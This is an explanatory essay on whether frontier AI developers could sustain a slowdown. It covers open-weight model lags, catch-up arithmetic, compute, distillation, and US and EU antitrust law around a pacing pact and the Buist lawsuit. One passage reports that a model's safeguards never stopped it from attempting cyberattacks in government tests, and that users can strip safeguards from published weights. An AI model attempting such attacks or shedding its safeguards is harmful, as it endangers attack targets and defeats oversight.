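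*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag behind closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Progress Index, a common scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

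Moonshot released nothing better in the last 29 of those days. The lag was 52 days when customers first got access through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, and 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking.

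| Model | Measured by | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Progress Index, December | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka | Progress Index, December | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models since January | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, April | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

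Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of a set of competition maths problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, the model was only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the leaders' real advantage may be longer than three months. The leaders may also have better unreleased models.

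The lead is longer for some abilities than for others. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much wider gap in hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the strongest US models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

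How close outsiders must get to undo the restraint depends on which danger the leaders want to reduce. If the leaders fear losing control of AI that improves itself, outsiders probably undo the restraint only by catching up with them. If they fear misuse, a weaker model without safeguards could be enough. In the tests, K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. UK AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards.

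### What would a pause do to the lead?

These lags show how long ago the leaders had the followers' present abilities. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the followers will need to reach the leaders' present level. The forward-looking gap determines how long a pause could last, and it may be the longer of the two. If Anthropic has doubled its speed, as METR estimated, a follower still moving at the old speed would need six months to match three months of Anthropic's progress.

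The measured gap also depends heavily on how often the leaders release models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index when it came out, three points below Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The gap grew because the leaders had released better models. If they had released nothing after October, Kimi would probably still be about three points behind. Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

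To see how long the leaders could hold back, suppose they are m months ahead, counted in months of progress at their normal speed. The followers advance at s times that speed, and the leaders slow down to a fraction p of it, where p = 0 is a full pause. Each month the followers gain s − p months of progress, so they catch up after

m/(s − p) months

If s is no greater than p, they never catch up.

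| Followers' speed, s | Lead, m | Leaders pause (p = 0) | Leaders go at half speed (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.75 | 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 6 months | Never caught |

If followers move as fast as the leaders normally do, slowing to half speed delays the frontier no more than pausing does. Followers three months behind would catch paused leaders in three months and half-speed leaders in six, and in both cases the frontier would end up three months behind where it would have been. Slowing down delays the frontier more than pausing only if the followers are slower than the leaders normally are. At three-quarters of the leaders' normal speed, followers would catch paused leaders in four months, leaving the frontier four months late. They would take a year to catch leaders going at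 half speed, and the frontier would then be six months late.

The leaders would probably speed up again before the followers caught up. If they wanted to stay at least a month ahead, the three-month pause would shrink to two. A foreseeable end also weakens restraint inside the group. If every leader could predict that the followers would catch up in March, a threat to end the pause would deter nobody in late February, because it was about to end anyway, and each leader would have a reason to restart before the others did. In practice they would know the date only roughly, which would help sustain restraint.

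### Do the followers depend on the leaders?

The followers' speed could change if the leaders stopped, because followers learn from the leaders. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*. They also learn from published research and from seeing which abilities are possible.

佘 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes the dispute over how much distillation matters. In late summer, US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI stepped up their efforts against it. For about three months, Chinese developers released smaller, faster models but no flagships, and some observers concluded that they had only ever advanced by copying. Moonshot says K3's gains came from its own architecture, and 佘 considers K3.1 Pro, which arrived after the countermeasures, the clearest counterexample to that conclusion. One model is limited evidence, since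 Moonshot may have collected answers earlier or found ways around the new defences. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so poorly at hacking.

Even if distillation matters a great deal, a pause would not stop the followers at once. They could keep learning from the models the leaders had already released until they approached the level of those models, and would then have to make progress on their own. Catching up is therefore likely to be faster than overtaking, and a value of s measured while the leaders are advancing may be too high for the last part of the gap. Leaders that stopped training but kept releasing finished models would continue to give followers material to copy.

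Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a reason not to count on a large slowdown. According to Franzen, it is a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot did not have to pretrain a new model. 佘 reports that it cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. Moonshot did this in about three months.

### Chips, rented computers and cheaper methods

In *Airtours* the small operators needed aircraft seats to expand. AI developers need chips, and Chinese developers have far fewer than the leaders. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment. They think the chips operating there are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is probably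 one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. They project that it will stay far behind until at least 2028.

Huawei can't easily make up the difference. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Its chips need a kind of fast memory that is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

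However, a follower may not need to match the leaders' capacity. In five or six weeks, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 used. The site could train such a model, but it could not also run as many experiments or serve as many customers as the leaders do.

Better methods reduce the disadvantage of having less computing power over time. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as the *Rosetta Stone* estimate suggests, a developer with a fourteenth of the leaders' computing power could match their current capabilities after about 18 months. Normally the leaders would have advanced by then, but if they had paused, the developer could catch up. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate without the leaders' research, which is doubtful because finding better methods also requires chips to run experiments.

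Followers can also rent chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computers at the equivalent of a million H100s this year, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips are the closest counterpart to the charter seats that the *Airtours* judges thought small operators could buy.

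The group has little control over this supply, because a follower that one cloud company turned away could rent from another. The US government has more control and could widen or narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

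### New entrants

A new developer would also need chips, but it could skip the most expensive part of the work by downloading K3.1 Pro and continuing to train it, much as Moonshot did with K3. Each open-weight release therefore permanently lowers the cost of entry. Holding three trillion parameters in memory, at one byte each, takes about 38 H100s. Many companies could obtain that many, but training the model further would take many more.

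Large companies from other industries have already come close to the frontier. Xiaomi, which is best known for its phones, made one of the models that K3.1 Pro overtook. A pause would make entry more attractive, because the leaders would no longer move far ahead during the two years an entrant might spend building a competitive model.

### Which customers would leave?

The tour operators' alleged strategy would have left some people without a holiday, but if AI developers paused, their customers would keep the models they already had. They would miss only better models they had never used, so few would leave immediately.

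The longer a pause lasted, the more reason customers would have to leave closed models. Interconnects describes the market as a balance between the value of the most intelligent model and the savings from using an open model once it can do a given task. The best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which keeps open models in a state of "perpetual catch-up". During a pause, closed models would stop adding new tasks, but open models would continue to take over existing ones.

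The savings can be large. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per word as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison, though it costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. UK AISI compared two models of similar ability on hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

Businesses that run large volumes of routine work would probably switch first, particularly if their software can easily swap models. Companies whose staff depend on one developer's tools would be more likely to wait, as would those that don't trust Chinese models. For that last group, Ergo may threaten the slowdown more than Kimi does, even though Ergo is about three months further behind.

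The slowdown could fail long before most customers had left. Losing even some business to outsiders makes restraint less profitable, so the members can tolerate less delay in detecting a deviation and close monitoring becomes more important.

Governments are the customers with the most influence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that they can run open-weight models on their own systems, so they do not depend on the leaders. A government could refuse to buy from any developer that lacks an evaluator's report on its training and internal use. This would extend the common pace to outsiders that wanted public contracts. But a defence ministry might demand the strongest model, even if it is unreleased, and turn to an outsider if the leaders refused.

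### Would investors accept it?

Investors could accept a slowdown if they thought that all the leaders would slow down and keep their customers. They have less reason to be patient if outsiders are catching up, because a leader might never recover the growth it gives up. Anthropic's investors may be especially sensitive to this risk. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) recounts that the company was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before it listed its shares. A share price that reflects such hopes could fall sharply during a long pause.

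Diversified shareholders may worry less about a company losing customers to a rival. Someone who owned shares in both Google and Amazon would lose less if customers moved from Gemini to Ergo. But executives answer to the shareholders of one company, whatever else those shareholders own.

### The regulatory-capture objection

A law could solve much of the problem by making outsiders keep to the same pace. It would also protect the leading developers from competition, which critics say is what those developers want. The critics' concern is *regulatory capture*, in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate instead of the public.

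Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race when he made them. He says Amodei has consistently called only for regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage over other AI companies, such as making everyone adopt the testing and auditing Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company would stay independent without a government behind them, because evaluators paid much less than the staff at the next desk would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm.

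The critics can draw another argument from the analysis of the lead. Leaders that pause alone lose their lead within months, but they keep it for as long as a law makes everyone pause.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has advocated regulation even when critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He argues that commercial pressure can start a race to the bottom, and that a company that declined to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. In his second essay, he adds that because many organisations can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on the precautions each developer takes. On this view, a rule that exempted entrants would leave out some of the developers most likely to cause harm.

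Both sides could be right, because a rule can both reduce the danger and protect the leaders. Which effect is likely to be larger depends on the rule's details. A required wait before reusing a model that advances the frontier would mainly delay whoever is ahead, which would help followers catch up. Compulsory audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so Google could easily afford them but a start-up might not. A rule that sufficiently capable models must have lasting safeguards would burden Amazon and Mistral much more than Anthropic, because nobody yet knows how to stop users from removing safeguards once they have the weights.

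Exempting small developers would answer part of the objection, but it would leave a gap if they could build on someone else's open-weight model. An exemption based on a model's abilities instead of a company's size would avoid this, though the tests for those abilities are imprecise. Karpf wants the government, not the industry, to shape binding rules, and such rules could restrain outsiders just as well.

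A US law would also leave out the closest followers. It could stop American companies from buying access to K3.1 Pro, but it could not stop Moonshot from training a successor. Amodei relies on his third step for that, an understanding with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Until such an understanding exists, a law that binds only American developers would protect the leaders from competition by Amazon and Meta while Moonshot kept closing the gap.

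## Is restraint without an agreement lawful?

Until governments set a common pace, AI developers that want one have to arrive at it themselves, and competition law limits how they can do that. Explicit collusion is illegal in both the United States and the European Union, but tacit collusion is lawful in the United States and usually lawful in the European Union, even when it raises prices. If developers discussed terms and checked on one another, a slowdown would be more likely to last but also more likely to break the law.

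### Parallel conduct in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Each requires an understanding between at least two parties, so a company that slows down alone does not violate Section 1, and neither do several companies that slow down because each has watched the others. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

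The law tolerates this restraint partly because courts could not easily order anything better. The law professor Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a firm with a few large rivals cannot help considering how they will react, and that a judge cannot sensibly order it to stop doing so.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and parallel conduct that independent decisions would explain just as well is not enough. Telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. None had entered, and the head of one had told a newspaper that entering another's territory might earn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory.

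### Concerted practices and collective dominance in the EU

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and *concerted practices*, in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough to establish a concerted practice. Article 101 also lists limits on "technical development" alongside limits on production, so a joint slowdown in AI research would fall within its wording.

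Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals doing. In *Wood Pulp*, producers announced their prices each quarter, often at nearly the same time and the same level, and the Commission fined most of them. In 1993 the Court of Justice annulled most of the Commission's decision. It held that parallel conduct does not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. The Court's experts had found other explanations, including that customers wanted the announcements and that news of prices travelled quickly through shared agents and the trade press.

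Article 102 could in theory apply even without contact between the developers. It prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, including one that several firms hold together, and one of its examples of abuse is limiting technical development "to the prejudice of consumers". The Commission would first have to prove collective dominance, which for tacit coordination means meeting the Airtours conditions. Article 102 could therefore apply only to a slowdown stable enough to meet them. Using it against a purely tacit slowdown would be largely unprecedented, and the developers would argue that consumers gain from avoiding a disaster.

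### When is a public announcement a signal to rivals?

AI developers have made most of their statements about pacing in public, which is a partial defence. Fourteen container shipping companies also announced their intended rate increases publicly, each doing so several times a year and usually three to five weeks in advance. The Commission was concerned that these notices were of little use to customers, because they gave the increase but not the full price, and the companies could change or withdraw them. A company could therefore test whether its rivals would follow before it risked losing business.

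The companies offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in July 2016 for three years from that December. They would stop publishing only the amount of an increase. Any price they announced had to include the main elements of the total, serve as a binding maximum, and appear no more than 31 days before it took effect. The Commission did not find that the companies had broken the law, so the case shows the Commission's concerns but not how a court would have ruled.

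By these standards, Anthropic's 14-day wait before reusing a new model looks fairly safe. The company has already decided on it, it applies whatever rivals do, and regulators and investors have their own reasons to want to know about it. Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" is closer to the shipping notices, since it concerns what all the developers might do and does not yet commit OpenAI to anything. However, unlike a notice of higher freight rates, it also invites public debate on public policy.

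Conditional statements are riskier. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupons, told investors on a conference call that the company would stop competing for its only major rival's customers, but would resume the price war if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge as unfair competition even if nobody accepts. Valassis settled in 2006. Anthropic made a statement of similar form in June, when it said it expected to slow down "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so."

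The deterrence condition in the Airtours test requires each developer to expect retaliation if it speeds up. Stating the threat openly would make that expectation clearer, but the statement could be used as evidence against the developer that made it.

### The lawsuit of 18 September 2026

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX, in a federal court in California. Stan (2026) describes the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times any loss they prove).

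The named plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the US who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and argue that a slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable. They do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through private agreements.

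The complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' same-day replies as the acceptance. It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It also relies on what followed. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a government waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the following day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. According to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026), they also allege that the coordination began months before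 September.

None of the four companies immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment the next day. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption comes closest to a defence, but he made it before the suit. Defendants in such cases nearly always ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, and a ruling often takes many months, so the allegations are probably still untested in December.

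### What more would the plaintiffs need?

The plaintiffs' theory has some support in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each knew the others had received it. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that competitors could form a conspiracy by accepting such an invitation "without previous agreement" among themselves. Amodei's essay was also an invitation to a joint plan, and everyone could see who else had received it.

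However, the distributors did what the letter asked, while the AI executives mostly endorsed an idea. A reply such as Musk's "Dario is right" contains no promise. The plaintiffs would need to show what each company committed to do, which is difficult because the companies have named different quantities to limit. They would also have to distinguish an agreement to slow down from a joint request for a law. Since the *Noerr* case of 1961, companies have been free to lobby together for legislation even if it would reduce competition, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to such lobbying.

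Lehane's confirmation is stronger evidence than the same-day replies because it shows private contact between the companies. Its weight as evidence depends on what they discussed. Weeks of work on testing methods or cyberattacks would be ordinary safety cooperation, but a single conversation about when to start the next training run could be enough to prove the plaintiffs' case. Minutes, messages and training schedules would show what the companies discussed, though the plaintiffs can usually demand these only if the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

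Courts require more evidence of an agreement as a lawsuit progresses. Customers accused four American mobile phone companies of fixing the price of text messages. In 2010 an appeals court let the case proceed, partly because the companies had met in a trade association and then changed their prices in the same unusual way. In 2015 the same court ruled for the companies because years of document requests had produced no adequate evidence of an agreement. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote both opinions, concluded in the second that tacit collusion does not violate antitrust law.

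The companies' conduct after September would also matter, because antitrust courts look for conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. OpenAI can explain its pauses by its security failures, and Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else. In late November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its latest Gemini model, which is hard to reconcile with a pact to slow down. The companies' best defence is therefore probably that they failed to coordinate.

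Finally, the plaintiffs must show that they lost something. They would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged pact, separating its effect from delays that had other causes. Even a small loss per subscriber could lead to large damages. If 20 million people pay $20 a month and the pact reduces the value of their subscriptions by 5%, the loss is $20 million a month, or $60 million after trebling. The plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

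### Why an effective pause looks like an agreement

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that designing a pause well makes the legal problem worse. A pause needs commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification and consequences for anyone who defects. These features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

They also correspond closely to what the Airtours test requires. Commitments supply the common terms, notification and verification supply monitoring, and consequences supply deterrence. But petrol stations can monitor one another without arranging anything, because they have to show drivers their prices. Developers don't display their training runs, so they have to create this transparency deliberately, and if they create it together they have taken a step towards an agreement.

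Felstead applies this to the four versions of pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Version | What connects the developers | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each pauses voluntarily, under public pressure | Nothing beyond what each can see | Low |
| Each contracts separately with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | One developer's failed test stops another's work | Intermediate |
| Developers agree to pause | Mutual promises | High |
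| The law requires a pause | The statute | Largely removed |

He adds that the safest version would achieve little, because one developer pausing alone would only change who is in front. He leaves out the case that matters most for tacit coordination, in which several developers each hold back independently while watching the others, ready to speed up if one of them does. This goes further than a unilateral pause but is not an agreement, and it is lawful under *Brooke Group*. A company could publish its own rule, invite inspection and change course when its rivals did, provided it never promised them anything or asked them for a promise.

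Developers can legally watch and match each other, but this may not help them much. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, groups of four that did not communicate failed to keep prices up, even though they could see and match each other's prices perfectly. Groups that discussed what to charge did much better, but the Sherman Act forbids that.

### Do separate contracts with evaluators solve the problem?

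Embedded evaluators are most compatible with lawful restraint when each developer hires them for its own reasons and the evaluators report publicly. For example, if METR publicly confirmed that Anthropic was keeping to its own 14-day wait, Anthropic would still not have promised its rivals anything.

A 1984 appeals court decision, *Ethyl*, supports this view. The FTC had challenged four makers of a petrol additive over practices that made it easier to follow one another's prices, such as giving customers extra notice of increases. It did not claim that they had agreed on these practices. The court ruled against the FTC, holding that without an agreement the agency needed evidence that the companies had anticompetitive intent or lacked an independent business reason for the practices. Anthropic has an obvious independent reason to admit evaluators, since it wants regulators and the public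 to trust its account of the risks.

The legal position weakens if a company's contract makes its obligations depend on a rival's conduct. In *Interstate Circuit*, each distributor dealt with the cinema chains separately, but its participation made sense only if the others joined. A contract requiring Anthropic to pause when OpenAI failed a test would link the two companies in much the same way, even if they never spoke. So would a clause under which a developer admitted METR only as long as its rivals did. Using the same evaluator is not a problem in itself, since competitors often share an auditor.

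Private reports to rivals would create a further problem. From 1996 until they withdrew it in 2023, US agencies had guidance on exchanging price and cost information in health care. Other industries also used this guidance, which treated an exchange as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than 25%. Developers monitoring a slowdown would want recent information about each company by name, and the four likely members would have been too few to meet the five-firm minimum.

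If reports covered only whether a company had kept its own published rule, they would reveal less about its plans, and publishing them would let customers and governments use them too. Nobody has tested this arrangement in court. It seems the most defensible way to improve monitoring without a new law, but each developer could still abandon its rule at any time.

### Would safety be a defence?

US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and Felstead thinks a court could treat a coordinated pause as one, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Per se offences can also lead to criminal charges.

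The per se rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), from which Felstead takes the per se principle, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams cannot stage a competition without agreeing on some rules. AI developers would struggle to use this argument, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing otherwise. A developer that defended a slowdown by saying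 competition in AI was too dangerous would make a very similar argument.

A court could give weight to two differences between the engineers' ban and an AI pause. The ban covered every project, however simple, while a pause could apply only after a model had failed a defined test. The possible harm from AI is also much larger and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks judges might be more charitable to a monitored pause of this kind, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

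Safety cooperation carries less legal risk if it doesn't limit the pace of development. Developers could agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities while each still decided what to do with the result. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for collective safety work than one might assume from the debate over a waiver.

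EU law lets firms defend a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause might meet the first two conditions if safer AI counts as progress. The last condition would be difficult to meet if all the leading developers joined, but a pause without one of them would be much less useful.

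### Two industries that held back technology

Carmakers have twice faced competition cases for jointly holding back technology that would have reduced pollution. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since at least 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They shared patents and, according to the government, agreed to install new equipment only on dates acceptable to all of them. The industry had presented its joint programme as a way to solve smog sooner.

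In 1964 the carmakers told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. Outside manufacturers disrupted this restraint when the state approved devices from four of them, which triggered a legal requirement for controls on the 1966 models. The carmakers soon found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. The case ended in a settlement in October 1969, about 16 years after the alleged conspiracy began. The companies paid no fine and admitted nothing, but they had to stop any joint delay and license the patents covered by the settlement without royalties.

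The European case concerned diesel cars whose exhaust systems use a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides. Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each could therefore be confident that the others would not clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, although all had the technology to do so.

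In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler, which had revealed the arrangement, paid nothing. The Commission had never before prohibited a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and joint work on dosing software.

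The carmakers withheld something that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would withhold something they think could endanger it. That difference would affect how a regulator used its discretion, but both carmaker cases concerned an alleged agreement to limit technical competition, not tacit collusion. Both groups of carmakers met regularly, and they needed to because rivals cannot see engineering decisions until a product reaches the market. AI developers might need meetings for much the same reason.

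### Waivers, guidance and legislation

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the government would not have to join. The waiver would make it easier for developers to discuss risks and tests, but it would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow down. Its protection would also depend on who granted it. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but their promise does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. Full protection would require an act of Congress.

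Altman's reply described a narrower task than the lawsuit implies. He welcomed federal safety requirements and said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". Admitting evaluators is work of that kind and needs no exemption. A shared limit on training is much harder to justify as part of that work.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance. Several favoured a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. One wanted guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a statute, and warned that weighing safety against competition would encourage agencies to consider many other social goals. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety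 under existing law.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) sets out options for the antitrust agencies and Congress. The agencies could replace the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and they have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research a rule-of-reason analysis and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests a narrow, time-limited exception for restrictions tied to specific risks. Another model is the 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats.

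| Proposal | What it would allow | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's narrow waiver | Certain safety conversations | Agreements on pace; private suits, unless Congress grants it |
| No waiver, as Altman prefers to start | Independent commitments and evaluators | Common limits |
| Guidelines or a business review letter | Cooperation within stated limits | Private and state lawsuits |
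| Amended research act | Restrictions tied to specific risks, under the rule of reason | Whether a court finds them reasonable |
| Exemption modelled on the cyber law | Sharing information about dangerous models | Agreements on pace |
| A legal duty to pause | Slowing down together | How to set the threshold |

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but also considers it the least likely in the near term. Washington does not seem inclined to grant an exemption either. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, not just conversations. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

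Felstead had some hope of new guidelines because the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old ones. But Ferguson has since questioned the sincerity of companies that seek safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

An American waiver would not protect the developers in Europe, where EU competition law applies to foreign companies that carry out an agreement there. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the EU has no equivalent waiver. Until 2004, companies could ask the Commission to exempt a particular agreement. In a decision published in 2000, it let manufacturers jointly stop making their least energy-efficient washing machines. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an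 exemption, and the only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

Developers could still ask the Commission for informal guidance. In 2020, it sent drug makers a comfort letter about working together to prevent shortages during the Covid pandemic. Such a letter does not bind courts, and cooperation to release fewer models would be harder to approve than cooperation to supply more medicine.

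### The case against an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. If developers can already hold useful talks lawfully, an exemption would mainly let them decide among themselves how fast to compete. The companies seeking the exemption would also gain the most from less competition.

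This view has some historical support. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, and the American carmakers described their smog programme as a public service. An exemption could do harm even if its first users were sincere, because they might keep using it after the danger had passed or apply it to matters that had little to do with safety.

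But calling the request a ruse does not explain why Anthropic has delayed its own training without any exemption, at some disadvantage to itself, or address the possibility that lawful talks will slow no one down. Felstead takes the danger seriously but also opposes a general exemption, and wants only a narrow mechanism with conditions against abuse. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should happen while Congress does nothing. If a slowdown is urgent, waiting for a law could be dangerous, but an exemption would leave the decision with four companies that compete for the same customers.
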